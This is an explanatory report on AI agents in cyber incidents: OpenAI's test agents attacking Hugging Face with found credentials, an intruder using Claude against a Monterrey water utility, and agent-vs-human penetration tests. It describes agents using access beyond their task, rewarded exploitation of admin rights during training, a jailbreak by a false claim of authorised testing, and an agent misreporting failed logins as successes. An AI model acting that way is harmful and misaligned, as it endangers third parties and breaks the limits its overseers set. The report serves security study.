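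Being stuck is strongly linked to searching, but the 93% does not show how much of that link came from impossibility itself. An agent that solves its task stops, while one that cannot keeps running and has more time to find the board. OpenAI found that participation could also rise with the amount of reasoning it allowed. Giving some agents a working way to report a broken task, much as Anthropic did in its reruns, would help separate these effects.

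METR thinks the agents searched Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, while OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions online. METR had AI agents sort the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. They found an interest in the scorer in 97 cases and an interest in solutions or records of other attempts in 89. The categories overlapped, and the investigators did not have time to check the results carefully.

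Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret text that counted as a correct answer. They did not submit it because they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. METR's understanding is that OpenAI ran no such check. If so, much of this effort rested on a mistake, and the agents could have received full marks without accessing Hugging Face. The case shows that an agent can do real damage while investigating a system it misunderstands.

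Unclear instructions explain less of the agents' behaviour here than in Anthropic's security tests. The agents were instructed to use only the specified weakness, and many recognised that Hugging Face was off limits. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A few held back. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious, and another avoided deleting or restarting anything. But of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began to spread rapidly, more than 90% soon joined it.

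### Training and safeguards

OpenAI also looked for the origins of this behaviour in training. Models learn partly through rewards for completing tasks, and some of the tasks were faulty. In one, an agent had to publish a post with a particular update time, but the website gave it no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, found that its browser had full administrator rights, and used them to change the time. It was rewarded for this, which made similar behaviour more likely. Here too, the agent had more access than the task required.

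OpenAI reviewed models' reasoning from past training and found that forbidden probing of infrastructure had increased during one of the runs that produced the main model. This fits the idea that rewards taught the model to search, but the finding covers part of one run, and OpenAI does not report a comparison run without the faulty tasks. The model was also becoming more capable as it trained, so it may have probed more partly because probing worked more often. METR's agreement excluded the question of how the behaviour arose, so METR's work provides no outside check on this explanation.

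The agents in the July tests ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI later built a test to measure how often models attack infrastructure outside their task. Adding the instructions and surrounding software from its products could reduce that rate by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also had a second model review recorded actions from the incident, and that model would have flagged most of the dangerous ones.

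These results are useful, but OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and reports only what the rate "can" fall to, with no range across models or tasks. One passage attributes the lower rate to the set-up used in ChatGPT, and another to the one used in Codex, its coding agent. Both experiments concern ExploitGym, so they do not show how an agent would behave if it got stuck while working in an office and could use a colleague's token.

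A hundredfold reduction in such behaviour might still leave exposed credentials at risk when many agents run at once. If the reduction had applied evenly to the 700 agents that joined the attack, about seven would still have joined, and it took only one to find and share the 14 credentials. Product instructions can also fail, as they did at PocketOS.

### The terms of the outside investigation

The three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 session records with the models' unedited reasoning, much more access than outsiders have had to most incidents of this kind. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

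The agreement covered only 26 June to 13 July, a period OpenAI chose, and nearly all the records dated from 7 July or later. This period excluded the first message board in May and the recovered key on 19 July. The investigators also agreed not to assess the safeguards, the full extent of the security breach or OpenAI's response. They could not run the main research model because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

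OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR says that, except where noted, the removals did not affect its conclusions. It also acknowledges that its wish to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of its drafting decisions.

Because there was so much material, the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to read the records. It made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. METR's counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than its account of the agents' motives, because counting depends less on a model's interpretation.

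### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, using a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It also accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and of creating a public nuisance, the legal term for interference with rights a community shares.

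California wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make the company give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant, according to Xinhua. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the lawsuit appears to single out one company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

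The complaint gives one side's allegations, but OpenAI's own chronology supports part of the case. The company knew before 8 July that agents had taken over its package store. It is less clear whether OpenAI could have predicted an attack on Hugging Face in particular. Agents had used exposed Hugging Face tokens in May, which would have been a direct warning if OpenAI had known, but the company does not say when it found out.

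The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to give investigators full details. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. Details of the other 50 or more could show whether agents often use credentials they find, or whether the Hugging Face attack was as unusual as OpenAI believes.

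## Monterrey water utility, 2026: a model recognises an industrial gateway

In January 2026 an intruder broke into the office network of a water and drainage utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and used Anthropic's Claude to explore it. The model identified a server that linked the office computers to the utility's industrial systems, although nobody had asked it to look for one. It then directed two rounds of automated password guessing against the server's login page. Every attempt failed, and investigators found no evidence that the intruder had reached the utility's operational technology (OT). A person was deliberately using the model to break in, unlike in the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI's agents attacked without anyone telling them to.

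### The intruder's files

Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, found the evidence in February while searching online for traces of current attacks. The intruder had left long conversations with Claude in public view, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). The conversations came from a campaign against Mexican government bodies that ran from December 2025 to February 2026 and collected tax, voter and civil registry records.

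Gambit asked Dragos, the industrial security firm that Colonial hired after its shutdown, to examine the attack on the water utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes more than 350 files and other traces of the intrusion. Most were malicious scripts that an AI model had written.

The intruder had Claude plan the intrusion, write the tools and revise them when something failed. OpenAI's GPT models processed the data that came back and turned it into structured reports in Spanish. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* names the products as Claude Code and GPT-4.1. Claude's largest program ran to 17,000 lines, though length does not indicate quality, and it relied on publicly known techniques. Dragos estimates that the model did days or weeks of development in hours.

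Claude objected at first, but the intruder claimed to be doing authorised security testing and kept trying until the model cooperated. It still refused some later requests. Anthropic and OpenAI both banned the accounts. OpenAI told reporters that its tools had refused the intruder's attempts to break its rules. That is hard to reconcile with GPT models having written reports from stolen data, unless OpenAI meant only the requests it had recognised as violations.

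The victims have confirmed little. The state of Jalisco denied any breach of its systems, the national electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access, and the water utility did not immediately comment. Reports also differ on the number of victims. Gambit counts nine government agencies, while Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* counts 11 organisations plus the utility.

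The published account of Monterrey therefore depends heavily on the intruder's own files. These files are probably good evidence that the logins failed, because the intruder had the model write up its progress on each victim in a separate folder, and a successful login would probably have been recorded there.

### What an industrial gateway does

The controllers at a pumping station use industrial protocols that ordinary office software cannot read. An industrial gateway translates their readings and passes them to the office network, so an engineer can check the level of a reservoir from a desk instead of driving out to it. Some gateways also carry instructions back to the equipment.

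The Monterrey server ran a gateway product called vNode and a platform for supervising industrial equipment. Staff could reach it through a web page on the internal network, and a single password protected the login. Dragos describes the platform as providing both monitoring and control. Depending on how the utility had configured it, an intruder who logged in might have been able to make changes to pumps or only view their readings.

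Few machines in a utility's office provide a route to its pumps, so an intruder who wants to reach the machinery has to find one that does. A gateway that shows only readings is still useful to an intruder, because the readings can reveal what equipment the utility has and how it normally runs.

The link also means that an intrusion in the office can force the operator to stop the machinery, as at Colonial. In a SANS Institute survey, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours (The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*).

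### Expertise the intruder seemed to lack

Claude found the gateway during a general survey of the office network. It recognised the software as industrial, classed it as valuable because of its connection to critical infrastructure, and recommended it as a priority target. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* reports that the intruder had not specifically asked for industrial systems. Dragos's main finding was that the intruder "had no meaningful OT knowledge" and that the AI provided it.

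Nobody has identified the intruder, so what they knew and planned has to be inferred from the files. Someone who knew about water systems might still have let the model do the searching. But the rest of the campaign aimed to collect identity records, and the intruder went back to stealing data elsewhere when the password guessing failed. Both facts fit someone who had no plan to attack a water system until the model suggested it.

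The model may not have needed deep knowledge to recognise the gateway, since anyone who had the product's name could have looked it up in a few minutes. It was harder to notice that this server, among all the others on the network, was worth looking up, and a thief searching for tax records had little reason to look into it.

Unfamiliarity has protected industrial systems in the past. *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) explains that the expertise and effort these systems require often discourage hackers. Far more attackers know how to break into office networks than into industrial plants, and Dragos argues that models will now lead some of them to target machinery. One intrusion cannot show how often that will happen, but the reasoning is sound, because an intruder already using a model to examine a network can get the suggestion to target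 machinery with almost no extra effort.

Dragos reports that Claude identified the gateway within hours of the intruder gaining access to the office network, and that doing this by hand typically takes considerably longer. The difference in speed is hard to judge because Dragos gives no figure for the manual work, and nobody has had a human intruder search the same network for comparison.

Recognising a gateway takes only a small part of an industrial engineer's knowledge. To cause a particular kind of damage, an attacker would need to understand what each pump does, what happens when it stops and which safety devices would activate. The intrusion ended before any of this knowledge was needed.

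An attacker without this knowledge can still do harm. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that even a failed attack could disrupt industrial systems, because they can react badly to unexpected traffic. A company's own agent could cause the same disruption while looking for something else.

Small Wars Journal's *Dragos Documents First LLM-Assisted Strike on Water Infrastructure in Mexico* (2026) overstates what the evidence shows. It calls the intrusion a "strike" and states that the attackers used AI to move from the office network to OT infrastructure, although it also reports that they failed to get into the OT systems.

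### Whether anyone had forgotten the gateway

The case is evidence that a model can interpret industrial software it comes across unexpectedly. Dragos does not describe the gateway as orphaned, undocumented or out of use, so the case is not evidence that an intruder took over a forgotten system. An engineer may have been responsible for the gateway, and staff may have used its web page every day.

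The same ability would work on a forgotten gateway. Even if everyone at the utility who understood the installation had left, the software would still display its name and the manufacturer's manuals would still be online. A model reading Knight's warning emails alongside the router's code might also have worked out what the emails meant.

A forgotten gateway would be easier to attack mainly because probably nobody would notice a burst of failed logins or have replaced an old password. In Monterrey, the model understood what the gateway was for, but its attempts to log in failed.

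### Speed without new industrial techniques

Dragos concludes that the models made the intruder faster but contributed no new industrial techniques. It also says its investigations of real attacks have not found AI independently breaking into and disrupting industrial systems, despite public alarm about the possibility.

Dragos has a commercial interest in the subject. Its *Your Partner in OT Cybersecurity* advertises monitoring and threat detection for industrial networks, and its analysis of Monterrey recommends both, arguing that prevention alone is becoming less effective. The advice may be good, but Monterrey is weak evidence for it, because the only defence known to have worked there was a password. Dragos' conclusion about techniques is more persuasive because a firm selling industrial security would have gained more from announcing a new kind of attack.

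That conclusion also applies to one intruder using the models available last winter. In July, OpenAI's agents exploited previously unknown flaws, though not in industrial equipment, so newer models may be able to go beyond the familiar methods used in Monterrey.

TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro, followed the same attacker separately and provides the best outside check on the campaign. Its paper *Vibe Hacking* draws on conversations exposed by one of the attacker's servers. It found that the attacker used the AI agent mainly as an assistant, supervising it and interrupting when it went in the wrong direction. According to Cybersecurity Dive (2026), Gambit likewise reports that the attackers broke into several victims' systems by hand.

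TrendAI also saw the agent fail against well-secured networks, where it could not find a way to move from one machine to the next. TrendAI writes that AI agents can speed up an attack but "cannot conjure vulnerabilities and misconfigurations". TrendAI sells security products too. Its analysis supports the view that a person stayed in charge of the campaign, but it does not discuss the gateway, so it does not independently confirm that Claude recognised the gateway unprompted.

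Other assessments mostly interpret Dragos's findings. WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, told its members in *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026) that AI was lowering the barrier to attacks on OT, though such attacks were not yet autonomous or highly sophisticated. Ari Ben Am of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, went further and told Cybersecurity Dive that attackers "no longer need" specialised industrial knowledge. The Monterrey intrusion supports only part of that claim, because the intruder needed no such knowledge to find the gateway but did not get far enough to test whether later steps would require it.

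### Attacks and tests since Monterrey

In September 2026 Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, described further AI-assisted intrusions at municipal water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador, as well as at government ministries and a transport organisation. It linked this campaign to the activity Gambit had reported. The attackers used language models to get past technical problems, but Unit 42 described data theft and no access to machinery.

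On 19 August, the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA issued a more serious warning in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026). They reported that attackers were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as legitimate monitoring tools, against programmable logic controllers, the small computers that operate equipment such as pumps. The agencies judged that the attackers were probably studying their targets and preparing for later disruption. They also wrote that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop working tools of this kind.

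This is stronger evidence than Monterrey that AI can substitute for industrial expertise, because the scripts were for the controllers themselves rather than a login page in an office. But it is weaker evidence that models can identify industrial systems unprompted, because these attackers were looking for controllers and used internet scanning services to find them.

In the advisory, the agencies also warn that when a contractor has remote access to a controller, the owner may not realise that the device is exposed. This is closer to the problem of forgotten connections, because the owner has no accurate record of what can reach the equipment, even though it is in daily use.

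Hackers were attacking American water systems at about the same time. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) reports that they affected the water pressure in some towns and that officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. The type of controller named in the advisory played a key role in those attacks. But the agencies do not state that an AI-generated script changed the pressure anywhere, so AI's role in the physical effects remains unclear.

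Experts told Sabin that AI was not fundamentally changing how hackers break into these systems. Attackers might once have had to buy a controller or study its technical manuals before targeting it, and AI shortens that preparation. This matches what Dragos found in Monterrey.

Frenos, another security company, tested the planning stage directly in research it published in October. It gave ten AI models information about industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps to a set objective. Sabin reports that results varied widely across 2,520 attempts to produce a complete attack plan.

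| Models | Attempts that produced a successful plan |
|---|---|
| The three best models | About 90% |
| Three others that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Best foreign model with downloadable weights | 36.2% |
| Best American model with downloadable weights | 5.2% |

Frenos did not name the models, which makes the results hard for others to check. It used a fairly simple set-up and thinks a better one could have raised the scores. The gap between the models still means that an attacker's choice of model could matter a great deal. Even models that Frenos placed at the frontier failed more than two-thirds of the time.

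The test left out the step that made Monterrey unusual. Frenos supplied the information about the targets, whereas in Monterrey Claude had to notice the gateway for itself. The test also measured plans rather than break-ins. Claude's plan for the gateway was plausible and might have passed a similar test, but it failed at the login page.

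## A university network, 2025: AI agents and human testers compared

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), published a month before the model's search at Monterrey, reports a direct comparison on a working university network. With the university's permission, ten security professionals and several AI agents looked for weaknesses in the same computers. One agent came second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. A third of the valid findings involved outdated systems or factory passwords that nobody had changed. Nobody has compared the Monterrey search with a person's.

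### The testers, the agents and the network

The target was a computer science network of about 8,000 machines in 12 sections, five of them accessible only through a VPN. Gray Swan, a security company whose staff co-wrote the paper, identifies the network as Stanford's in *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals*. The university already scanned for known weaknesses every month, set deadlines for fixing them and had strict rules on software updates.

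The researchers paid each tester $2,000 and asked for at least ten hours of work within four days. Seven of the ten had previously found flaws in software with thousands of users or more. Every tester got a login with a student's permissions.

The researchers also ran six existing agents and two versions of ARTEMIS, an agent they built. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model divides the task and starts further agents to investigate several machines at once. A separate component tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. One version ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, and the other combined models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Both ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted.

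Three of the existing agents found nothing, because Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task and Incalmo stalled early. ARTEMIS used the same underlying models as Claude Code and MAPTA but never refused. The refusals therefore depended on the software and instructions around the model, so the owner of a neglected server cannot rely on agents refusing to attack it.

A researcher watched every agent session and could end it by stopping the program, shutting down its machine or cutting its connection. A member of the university's IT staff also monitored the network. The rules prohibited destructive actions, and the agents' instructions listed the addresses they could test. No agent went outside that list, unlike the models in Anthropic's security tests, which were given no such list. There were too few sessions, all of them supervised, to show how much the written list contributed.

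### Scores, errors and costs

The researchers gave each valid weakness 1 to 8 points for severity, 1 to 10 for how hard it was to find, and 1 to 10 for how hard it was to exploit. If a tester confirmed a weakness without exploiting it, the researchers subtracted a fifth of the exploitation score instead of adding all of it. For example, logging in to a critical device with its factory password earned 8 + 3 + 3 = 14 points. Confirming that a critical server-management device was outdated, without breaking in, typically earned 8 + 2 − 1 = 9.

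| Place | Tester or agent | Findings submitted | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best human tester | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| 3 | Second-best human tester | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

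The high placing depends little on the formula. The better version of ARTEMIS would also have come second on severity alone, and third on difficulty or on the number of valid findings. The human testers were much more accurate, though. Of their 71 submissions, 69 were valid (97%), compared with 15 of 22 (68%) for the two versions of ARTEMIS.

The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional at $60. The version that cost $18 an hour came seventh, though the paper's summary gives that price after mentioning the second place. The $18 and $59 figures cover only the fees for using the models, not the cost of the researcher who had to watch.

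### Old software and factory passwords

In the paper's full list of submissions, 32 of the 96 valid entries have titles that mention a factory password or something outdated, unpatched or otherwise obsolete.

| Valid entries | Human testers | ARTEMIS, both versions | Other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory password or similar default | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Outdated software, devices or encryption | 12 | 1 | 4 |
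| All valid entries | 69 | 15 | 12 |

People submitted 22 of these 32 entries and agents submitted ten. These made up 32% of the people's valid entries and 37% of the agents', so the agents showed no special talent for finding old equipment. Many entries also overlap. For example, six testers reported a factory password on an iDRAC, a small computer inside a Dell server for managing it remotely. Nine of the 12 human entries for outdated systems came from one person.

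A count by title probably misses some cases. For instance, one tester got past the login on a Dell server-management program. The title does not mention the program's age, but the paper elsewhere describes such servers as outdated.

The entries are better evidence that the machines were neglected than that they were forgotten. Lin and colleagues do not report who was responsible for the machines or whether anyone still used them, and a newly installed device can also have a factory password. One entry from the second-placed agent more strongly suggests forgotten machines. According to its title, research servers that let anyone in without a password were already hosting malware, which an attentive owner would probably have noticed.

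All of these weaknesses existed despite the monthly scans. The scans may have missed them, or the people responsible may not have acted on the results. Colonial's hired testers had also failed to find its old VPN.

### Whether age protected any system

The weaknesses in these old systems were easy to detect, and none of the 32 entries scored above 3 out of 10 for difficulty. A score of 2 means that an automatic scanner can find the weakness, and 3 means that a simple check using information from the web is enough. Old software can be easier to assess than new software because other people have already published its flaws.

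Factory passwords were very easy to exploit, scoring only 2 or 3 for difficulty, while outdated software scored between 4 and 8. An old program with a published flaw may therefore still take some work to attack. The tester who listed nine outdated systems had a low total for difficulty, which suggests that he or she confirmed nearly all of them without exploiting them. Most of the passwords would also have been very easy to change, since 13 of the 15 entries got the lowest possible score for difficulty of repair.

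The paper describes one server whose age seems to have protected it from people. Six of the ten testers found a weakness in an iDRAC with a modern web page. An older iDRAC had the same weakness, but its encryption was so outdated that modern browsers refused to open the page, and the testers gave up. Both versions of ARTEMIS, which worked from a command line instead of a browser, got into the older iDRAC.

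In the full list of findings, the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS reported two such devices, an iDRAC6 and an iDRAC7, so the older server was probably the iDRAC6. Two human testers also submitted entries about an iDRAC6, one of them for a factory password. The published list hides the addresses, so they may have found a different machine. If it was the same machine, the claim that no person found the weakness is wrong.

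The agents also had no tools that the human testers lacked, because everyone worked on the same kind of prepared computer. Any tester could have reached the old server from the command line. But the testers had limited time and thousands of other machines to try, so they had good reason to move on when they saw an error message. The server was protected only by being inconvenient to open in a browser, which did not hinder software that never used one.

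Weak systems can also go unnoticed in a large network because nobody has time to examine everything. The ten testers found 49 different weaknesses between them, and most of these were each found by only one or two people. The tester who came third overall noted an open directory server (which stores information about users and machines) but never went back to it. When ARTEMIS noticed something similar, it immediately started another agent to investigate.

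The better version of ARTEMIS found only nine valid weaknesses in ten hours. Each agent missed many vulnerable systems, as did each human tester. Such misses can protect a forgotten machine for a time, which depends mainly on the cost of searching again.

Agents can also find credentials that were left behind recently. In the June 2026 laboratory study *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues accidentally left administrator credentials in a setup file, and in one run an agent found and used them. The test network was isolated, but any busy IT team could make the same mistake.

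### What the agents missed

ARTEMIS's clearest failure involved TinyPilot, a device that gives remote access to a computer's screen and keyboard. Eight of the ten human testers found that it let them control a Windows machine without a login. ARTEMIS relied on text, which had helped it with the old iDRAC but made TinyPilot's graphical page hard to use. So it searched the web for known flaws, reported some minor configuration faults and moved on.

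The researchers then gave the GPT-5 version five attempts at each of four weaknesses it had missed, with a different level of help each time. It found every weakness at least once, but succeeded in only eight of the 20 attempts. With little help, it often reported a less important problem on the same machine and never reached the serious one. Lin and colleagues conclude that it had more trouble recognising which signs mattered than carrying out the attack.

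ARTEMIS also reported successes that had not happened. In one case it tried default passwords on a website, was sent back to the login page, and took the normal-looking response to mean that the login had worked. A person looking at the screen would have seen the mistake at once. An organisation using agents to inventory its old systems would need staff to check the entries for errors like this.

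The other agents mostly stopped too soon. Codex finished in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours. GPT-5 scored 38.6 points in Codex and 53.2 in ARTEMIS, so a test of one agent can underestimate what its model could do with better software around it.

### How far the comparison goes

The study covered one network and ten people, a sample the researchers acknowledge was too small for useful statistical tests. Each version of ARTEMIS had only one scored run. The gap between second and third place was about five points, less than the score for finding one factory password on a critical device, so another run could easily have changed the order.

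The test was easier than a real attack in that the IT staff knew about it and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. But it was also shorter than professional tests, which usually last one or two weeks, and the people might have used the extra time better than the agents. The best human had also done a lot of searching before the official start.

ARTEMIS may also have had indirect help from a person's work on the same network. The researchers designed a second version of its software after comparing its approach with that of one of the strongest human testers. The paper does not make clear whether this was the version that placed second.

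The study's most obvious limit is the age of its models. Lin and colleagues presented the paper in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, but GPT-5 and the other models date from 2025, and newer ones have long since surpassed them. The results are best read as a minimum for what agents can do now, especially where the difficulty was recognising what mattered.

### Results from 2026

The best public measurements since then come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI uses cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to complete a whole attack by itself. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two early ranges. The models' results kept improving as they used more computing power, with no sign of levelling off.

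Irregular, the company that built the misconfigured environment in Anthropic's security tests, runs a different kind of test. According to its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the FrontierCyber suite consists of separate challenges on real systems, and Irregular carried out the evaluation with OpenAI.

| Test | Model | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended company network | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
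| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, an industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| FrontierCyber | GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 of 226 |
| FrontierCyber | GPT-6 Astra | 86 of 226 |
| Zero Energy, a better-defended company network | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI reported the results for the first two ranges in the spring and the Zero Energy results on 1 December, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI had not planted a way into Zero Energy, so the models had to find their own, which was close to what ARTEMIS had found hardest. The network also followed many recommended security practices, so the result is weak evidence about forgotten equipment. But a model that can find its own way through a well-kept network should have less trouble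 with a neglected one.

GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per successful run (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The better version of ARTEMIS had cost $944 for 16 hours. The tasks differed, so the figures don't show that the same work became cheaper, but a small criminal group could afford repeated searches.

The Zero Energy results also call for caution, because the models ran with their cyber safeguards turned off and faced no human defenders. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a setup error also gave them a head start. AISI nevertheless regards its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is reasonable for a simulation, where more computing or better software might raise the scores,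 but less convincing for a real company, whose staff might notice an intruder during those 15 hours.

Testing models with their safeguards off is fairly realistic, because anyone can remove the safeguards from a model with downloadable weights. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's estimate that such models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones. If that gap lasted, they would match GPT-6.2 Astra between the spring and early summer of 2027. AISI warns, however, that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the largest recent jumps. Defenders can use the same abilities. In a two-week exercise, AISI used models to find and fix several real faults in a test copy of its own research platform.

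Commenting on old systems, Richard Horne, chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, blamed the growing risk on "vulnerabilities that have been tolerated for far too long" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). At the start of November, AI was helping to uncover more weaknesses, but officials had not yet seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting them.

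Three weeks later the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September and said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). That fits the university's results, where both people and agents used familiar weaknesses to gain administrator access. But the NCSC's statement does not distinguish forgotten machines from those in daily use.

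## Finding and recording forgotten automation

Nobody has counted forgotten scripts directly. The available figures cover things that software can search for, such as passwords in public code or accounts idle for months. Most of these figures come from companies that sell the search tools and benefit from alarming results.

### Credentials left in the open

The biggest count comes from GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 28.65 million new secrets in public code there in 2025, 34% more than the year before. A secret is any password, key or token that should be private. GitGuardian, which sells software for detecting secrets, searched about 1.94 billion commits (saved changes to code). It filtered out strings that only looked like secrets, but the total is not a count of working credentials.

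GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to outside tools. Of these, 2,117 (8.8%) worked when tested. That is probably a minimum, because GitGuardian cannot test every kind of key. It partly blames the setup guides for popular MCP tools, which show users how to put a key directly in the file. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, the programs that link a model to a tool, which found that 88% need credentials and 53% rely on fixed keys or tokens.

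Coding agents also help put secrets into public code. In 2025, 3.2% of public commits co-written with Claude Code contained a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. By December the rate had dropped to about the human level. Commits written with Claude Code were about twice as long for much of the year, which may explain part of the difference.

Exposed credentials can keep working for years. GitGuardian retested secrets that it had found working in 2022, and nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and more than 64% in January 2026. Fewer than one in ten of the remaining secrets stopped working during that year. At that rate, half of the secrets still working in January 2026 would still work in late 2033. GitGuardian does not give the sample size.

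Verizon's yearly study of data breaches found a much shorter median time of 94 days to deal with a secret leaked on GitHub, according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR*. GitGuardian notes that the sample was only 141 leaks. The two figures could both be right, because a median repair time would normally cover only leaks that somebody fixed, while GitGuardian's retest includes leaks that nobody fixed.

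The best evidence comes from *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026), a university study of about ten million websites. It found 1,748 working keys for 14 services, including cloud and payment companies. The keys had been public for 12 months on average. The researchers emailed the owners, then checked daily for two weeks and again after about six months.

| | Before the warning | After 14 days | After 172 days |
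|---|---|---|---|
| Keys visible on the websites | 1,405 | 706 | 1,019 |
| Keys that still worked | 1,175 | 865 | 660 |

The starting totals differ, probably because some services blocked the researchers' tests. Within two weeks, owners had taken half the keys off their websites but cancelled only about a quarter. Removing a key from a page is easier than cancelling it but protects less, because old copies of the page survive. Some keys later reappeared, which Demir and colleagues think was accidental. More than half the keys still worked six months after the warning.

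Credentials removed from code can remain in copies of it. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examines skills, which are add-on packages for AI agents. After leaked credentials were removed from 107 code repositories, they remained in more than 50 independent copies.

GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of internal code repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones. In 28% of the incidents it recorded, the secret was only in places such as chat messages, support tickets and shared documents. It also analysed data that the malicious program Shai-Hulud 2 had collected from 6,943 machines, and found 33,185 different secrets, at least 3,760 of which still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, so an agent searching files for something else might come across one.

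### Accounts without owners

Veza (2025) and Orchid Security (2026), two companies that sell account security, have published figures on ownerless accounts. Orchid's appear in *Two-Thirds of Nonhuman Accounts Are Unseen and Unmanaged*. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a similar study by Arrakis Security of AI agents at its own customers.

| Company | What it examined | What it found |
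|---|---|---|
| Veza | Millions of accounts at large companies worldwide | 38% of accounts were dormant, and 8% (824,000) had no owner in personnel records |
| Orchid Security | Business applications in North America and Europe, April 2025 to March 2026 | 40% of accounts were orphaned, and 67% of program accounts existed only inside an application |
| Arrakis Security | Thousands of AI agents over 12 weeks | 76% of enabled agents had not run for 60 days, and 44% had not run for 180 days |

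Orchid found a share of orphaned accounts five times Veza's, probably because the two looked in different places. Help Net Security's *Non-human identities push identity security into uncharted territory* explains that Veza's percentages refer to users of companies' central login systems. Orchid looked inside applications, which may have accounts that the central system has never listed. Neither percentage is a safe estimate for any other organisation.

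Even the total number of machine accounts is uncertain. Veza counts 17 for every human user, O'Reilly cites estimates of 45 and 82, and Kurtz and Krawiecka mention ratios as high as 144 to 1.

The dormant agents are a new kind of legacy automation. An unverified web request from outside the company could still start about a quarter of them. Of all the agents in the study, 19% used keys that never expire. Pogorelec reports that Tal Baron, Arrakis's chief executive, blames a lack of ownership, since most companies make no one responsible for removing unused agents.

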